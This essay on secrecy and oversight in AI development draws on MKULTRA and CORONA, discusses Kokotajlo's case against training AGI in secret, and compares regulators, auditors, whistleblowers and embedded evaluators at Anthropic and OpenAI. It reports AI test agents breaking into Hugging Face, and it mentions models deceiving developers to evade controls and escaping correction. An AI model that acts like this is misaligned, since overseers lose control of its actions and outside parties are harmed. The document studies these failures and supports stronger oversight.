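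Frank Olson, an Army employee, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after CIA staff gave him LSD without his knowledge. Internal investigators accused Gottlieb's division of neglecting normal precautions. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter but did not formally reprimand him or end the experiments, and nobody extended the investigation to the rest of MKULTRA. The official who was the CIA's inspector general in 1957 strongly opposed the programme when he eventually learned of it, and might have stopped it that year if anyone had told him.

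After nearly ten years, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. He later destroyed the files on the orders of Richard Helms, by then the agency's director, and this hampered the investigations that followed.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, grew out of an Air Force project that was secret from the Soviet Union but fairly open within the government. Congress received and approved its details. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, barred his engineers from building even a mock-up without his permission. Nobody had yet put a satellite in orbit, and he worried about waste and unreliable technology. When he refused to approve serious development, the engineers planned to cancel the project publicly and restart it secretly through the CIA, whose director could spend money without receipts.

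Joseph and Poznansky use the two cases to argue that secrecy produces shameful failures but also breakthroughs that an open organisation would have rejected. But CORONA is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before CORONA won approval. The launch changed so many minds about satellites that Joseph and Poznansky treat what followed as effectively a separate case, and it might have changed the Air Force's mind too.

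President Eisenhower also approved CORONA himself, apparently in a note on the back of an envelope. Joseph and Poznansky think this informality fits their account of deniability. But Eisenhower knew what he was approving, whereas Dulles had made sure not to know what he was approving. CORONA was secret from Moscow and most of Washington, but not from the person responsible for it. It was also easier to judge, because usable photographs showed whether a satellite had worked. Outsiders had no comparable way to tell whether Gottlieb's experiments were achieving anything.

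### The case against training AGI in secret

An AI project could be kept secret in the same way and give its developers much more power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected them to wait longer once they had AGI. A company could use the system to speed up its research while hiding it from competitors, critics and anyone who might shut the project down.

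In a secret programme, only a few dozen people would check whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports. Those executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and which safety measures were worth a delay. They would probably consult few outside experts, because each one could leak information.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman system that the insiders wrongly believed to be aligned. Such a system might prevent them from noticing or correcting the fault. If the system did do what they wanted, a handful of people would have unprecedented power. He did not expect the White House to be much of a check. A president who had already joined the project might see a whistleblower as a traitor, and would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims.

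The security argument for closed development is that publicity would make rivals race harder and help spies and terrorists learn sooner what was possible. Kokotajlo no longer expects publicity to speed rivals up, and he thinks the Chinese government will probably find out by spying anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If the same thing happened with AGI, secrecy would mainly keep Americans uninformed.

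He would still keep the weights secret. The public would learn what the newest systems can do and see the company's safety case, its evidence and argument that a system is safe enough. At least 10,000 outside researchers could use the company's internal models under heavy monitoring, without receiving copies. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

The comparison with Stalin has limits, because Kokotajlo himself expects AI companies to improve their security, and a company that succeeded would be keeping real secrets from Beijing. It would also be hard to vet 10,000 researchers, any of whom could report a model's abilities to a foreign government. His argument is strongest for the safety case, since an explanation of why a system is safe should usually do little to help a rival build one.

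A reader who replied to the essay doubted that publicity would spread power more widely. Whoever chose a superhuman system's goals would still hold the power, and the government would probably take control if the developers announced what they had. This is a serious objection to the hope that openness prevents a concentration of power, but not to the argument that more experts would find more errors.

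### Five kinds of overseer

Most governments and companies would refuse openness on that scale. The usual alternative is to give a smaller group access and hope that everyone else trusts that group.

| Remedy | What overseers can see | Who chooses them | What they can publish | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislators and inspectors general | Secret briefings and files | Voters and party leaders choose the legislators; the president appoints the CIA's inspector general | Mostly general conclusions | Budget cuts, new laws or prosecution |
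| Confidential reports to regulators | What companies report, plus what the law lets officials demand | The government | Usually summaries | Fines or orders |
| Outside auditors | Records and systems covered by the audit | Usually the company | Whatever the law or contract allows | Depends on the law or the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, over weeks or months | So far, the company | Findings, with redactions | Mainly bad publicity |
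| Whistleblower channels | What one employee knows | The law or the company names the recipients | Depends on the recipient | An investigation, or retaliation against the employee |

The United States strengthened oversight of its spies after scandals such as MKULTRA. Congress created permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, and a 1989 law gave the CIA an inspector general whose appointment the Senate must confirm. The CIA's director can still stop an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees within seven days. Committee members can cut a programme's budget, a power most AI evaluators lack. But the members generally can't tell voters what they know, or share it with an outside scientist who lacks clearance.

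The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies heavily on confidential reports. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, including source code.

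A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. The public may see only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

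The act covers less of a secret programme than these powers suggest. It exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, so it might barely cover an AGI project that stayed inside a laboratory.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose more about their internal work. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years.

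SB 53 does not require an outside audit, though a developer must say how far it used outside evaluators. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company in the strictest category. The law also defines a reportable incident quite narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could break into another company's computers without clearly meeting either definition.

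Whistleblowers can tell overseers about things they didn't think to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he was right, evaluators could lose useful information whatever the reason for the dismissals.

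### What outsiders could learn about the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI investigated with access to its own systems and staff, and decided what to put in its technical report. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, investigated separately. They at first had only two days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), later invitations brought the total to six days.

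METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read them all in six full days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through nearly 4,000 a day. Instead, they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and acknowledged that these had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Access to more records would not have helped much without more time to read them.

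The outsiders still published their own findings, including that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But three people who arrive weeks later can't do the job of a permanent overseer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models, which outsiders usually ran shortly before release, could not have caught the problem either, because it arose much earlier in development. This supports Kokotajlo's concern about what happens before a company announces a model.

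### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. According to CNBC, it encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

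Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded in October by proposing its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable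 but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, much as governments have to trust a confidential international inspectorate.

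Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of chemical and biological risks. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

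OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has the longest assignment with a stated length. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work at OpenAI on models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's.

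| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | An approved team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected tests |
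| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| What it may say about the limits | It may dispute redactions publicly | It may explain how they affected its conclusions | It may say what OpenAI refused and whether this mattered |

Transluce can't publish what it finds in an internal-only model, although an embedded evaluator should have its biggest advantage over outsiders there. Its unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives someone with authority over the company a chance to act, but the public will have to take the committee's response on trust.

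METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI says this first assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

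Critics have focused on access to staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

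Those answers are reasonable for a pilot. But employees are less likely to report what their employer would rather hide if the employer knows they are speaking. Gottlieb's managers remained ignorant partly because they heard about MKULTRA mostly from the people running it.

By the end of November, Anthropic had given one evaluator something close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents its programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The accord's wording sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge, because a company can "partner" with an auditor without giving it the access an employee has.

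According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but a regulator chooses bank inspectors and can act on their findings, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish. The government can punish an AI company more directly through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

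### Whether a rival would be convinced

A country's citizens mostly want to know whether an AI company is careful and whether it is abusing its power. A foreign government also wants to know whether the company is helping the armed forces, how far ahead it is, and whether officials would take over its models in a crisis. The announced assignments of METR, Apollo and Transluce mostly concern how models behave and whether the companies would notice a problem. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed comes closest to the questions a rival government would ask, but Anthropic removed evidence from it partly to keep competitors, including Chinese companies, from catching up.

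Chinese officials would have little reason to accept the evaluators' word, because American companies chose them and an American intelligence agency might have recruited one. American officials would have the same doubts about evaluators chosen by a Chinese company. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Laws are harder to change, but the EU's exemption for defence and national security excludes the programmes that would worry a rival most.

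A rival could still learn something from domestic oversight. It would probably believe a damaging report, because the company being evaluated would have wanted to prevent it. If METR found that an American developer had broken a limit agreed with China, Chinese officials would not care who had chosen METR. They would learn much less from a report that found nothing wrong, since the evaluators might not have seen the relevant systems.

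News that AI is speeding up an American company's research may lead voters to support regulation, but it may also lead Chinese officials to hurry their own AI work. Keeping such news secret isn't necessarily safer. The CIA started MKULTRA partly because it imagined that enemies had made progress in mind control.

A Chinese team with METR's access would reassure Beijing far more than METR does, but no American company could safely admit one. A company can give evaluators employee-like access only if it trusts them roughly as much as its own staff. Arms control has to work between governments that don't trust each other, so a rival would need evidence it could check without such access, such as sealed measurements or random samples of computing records.
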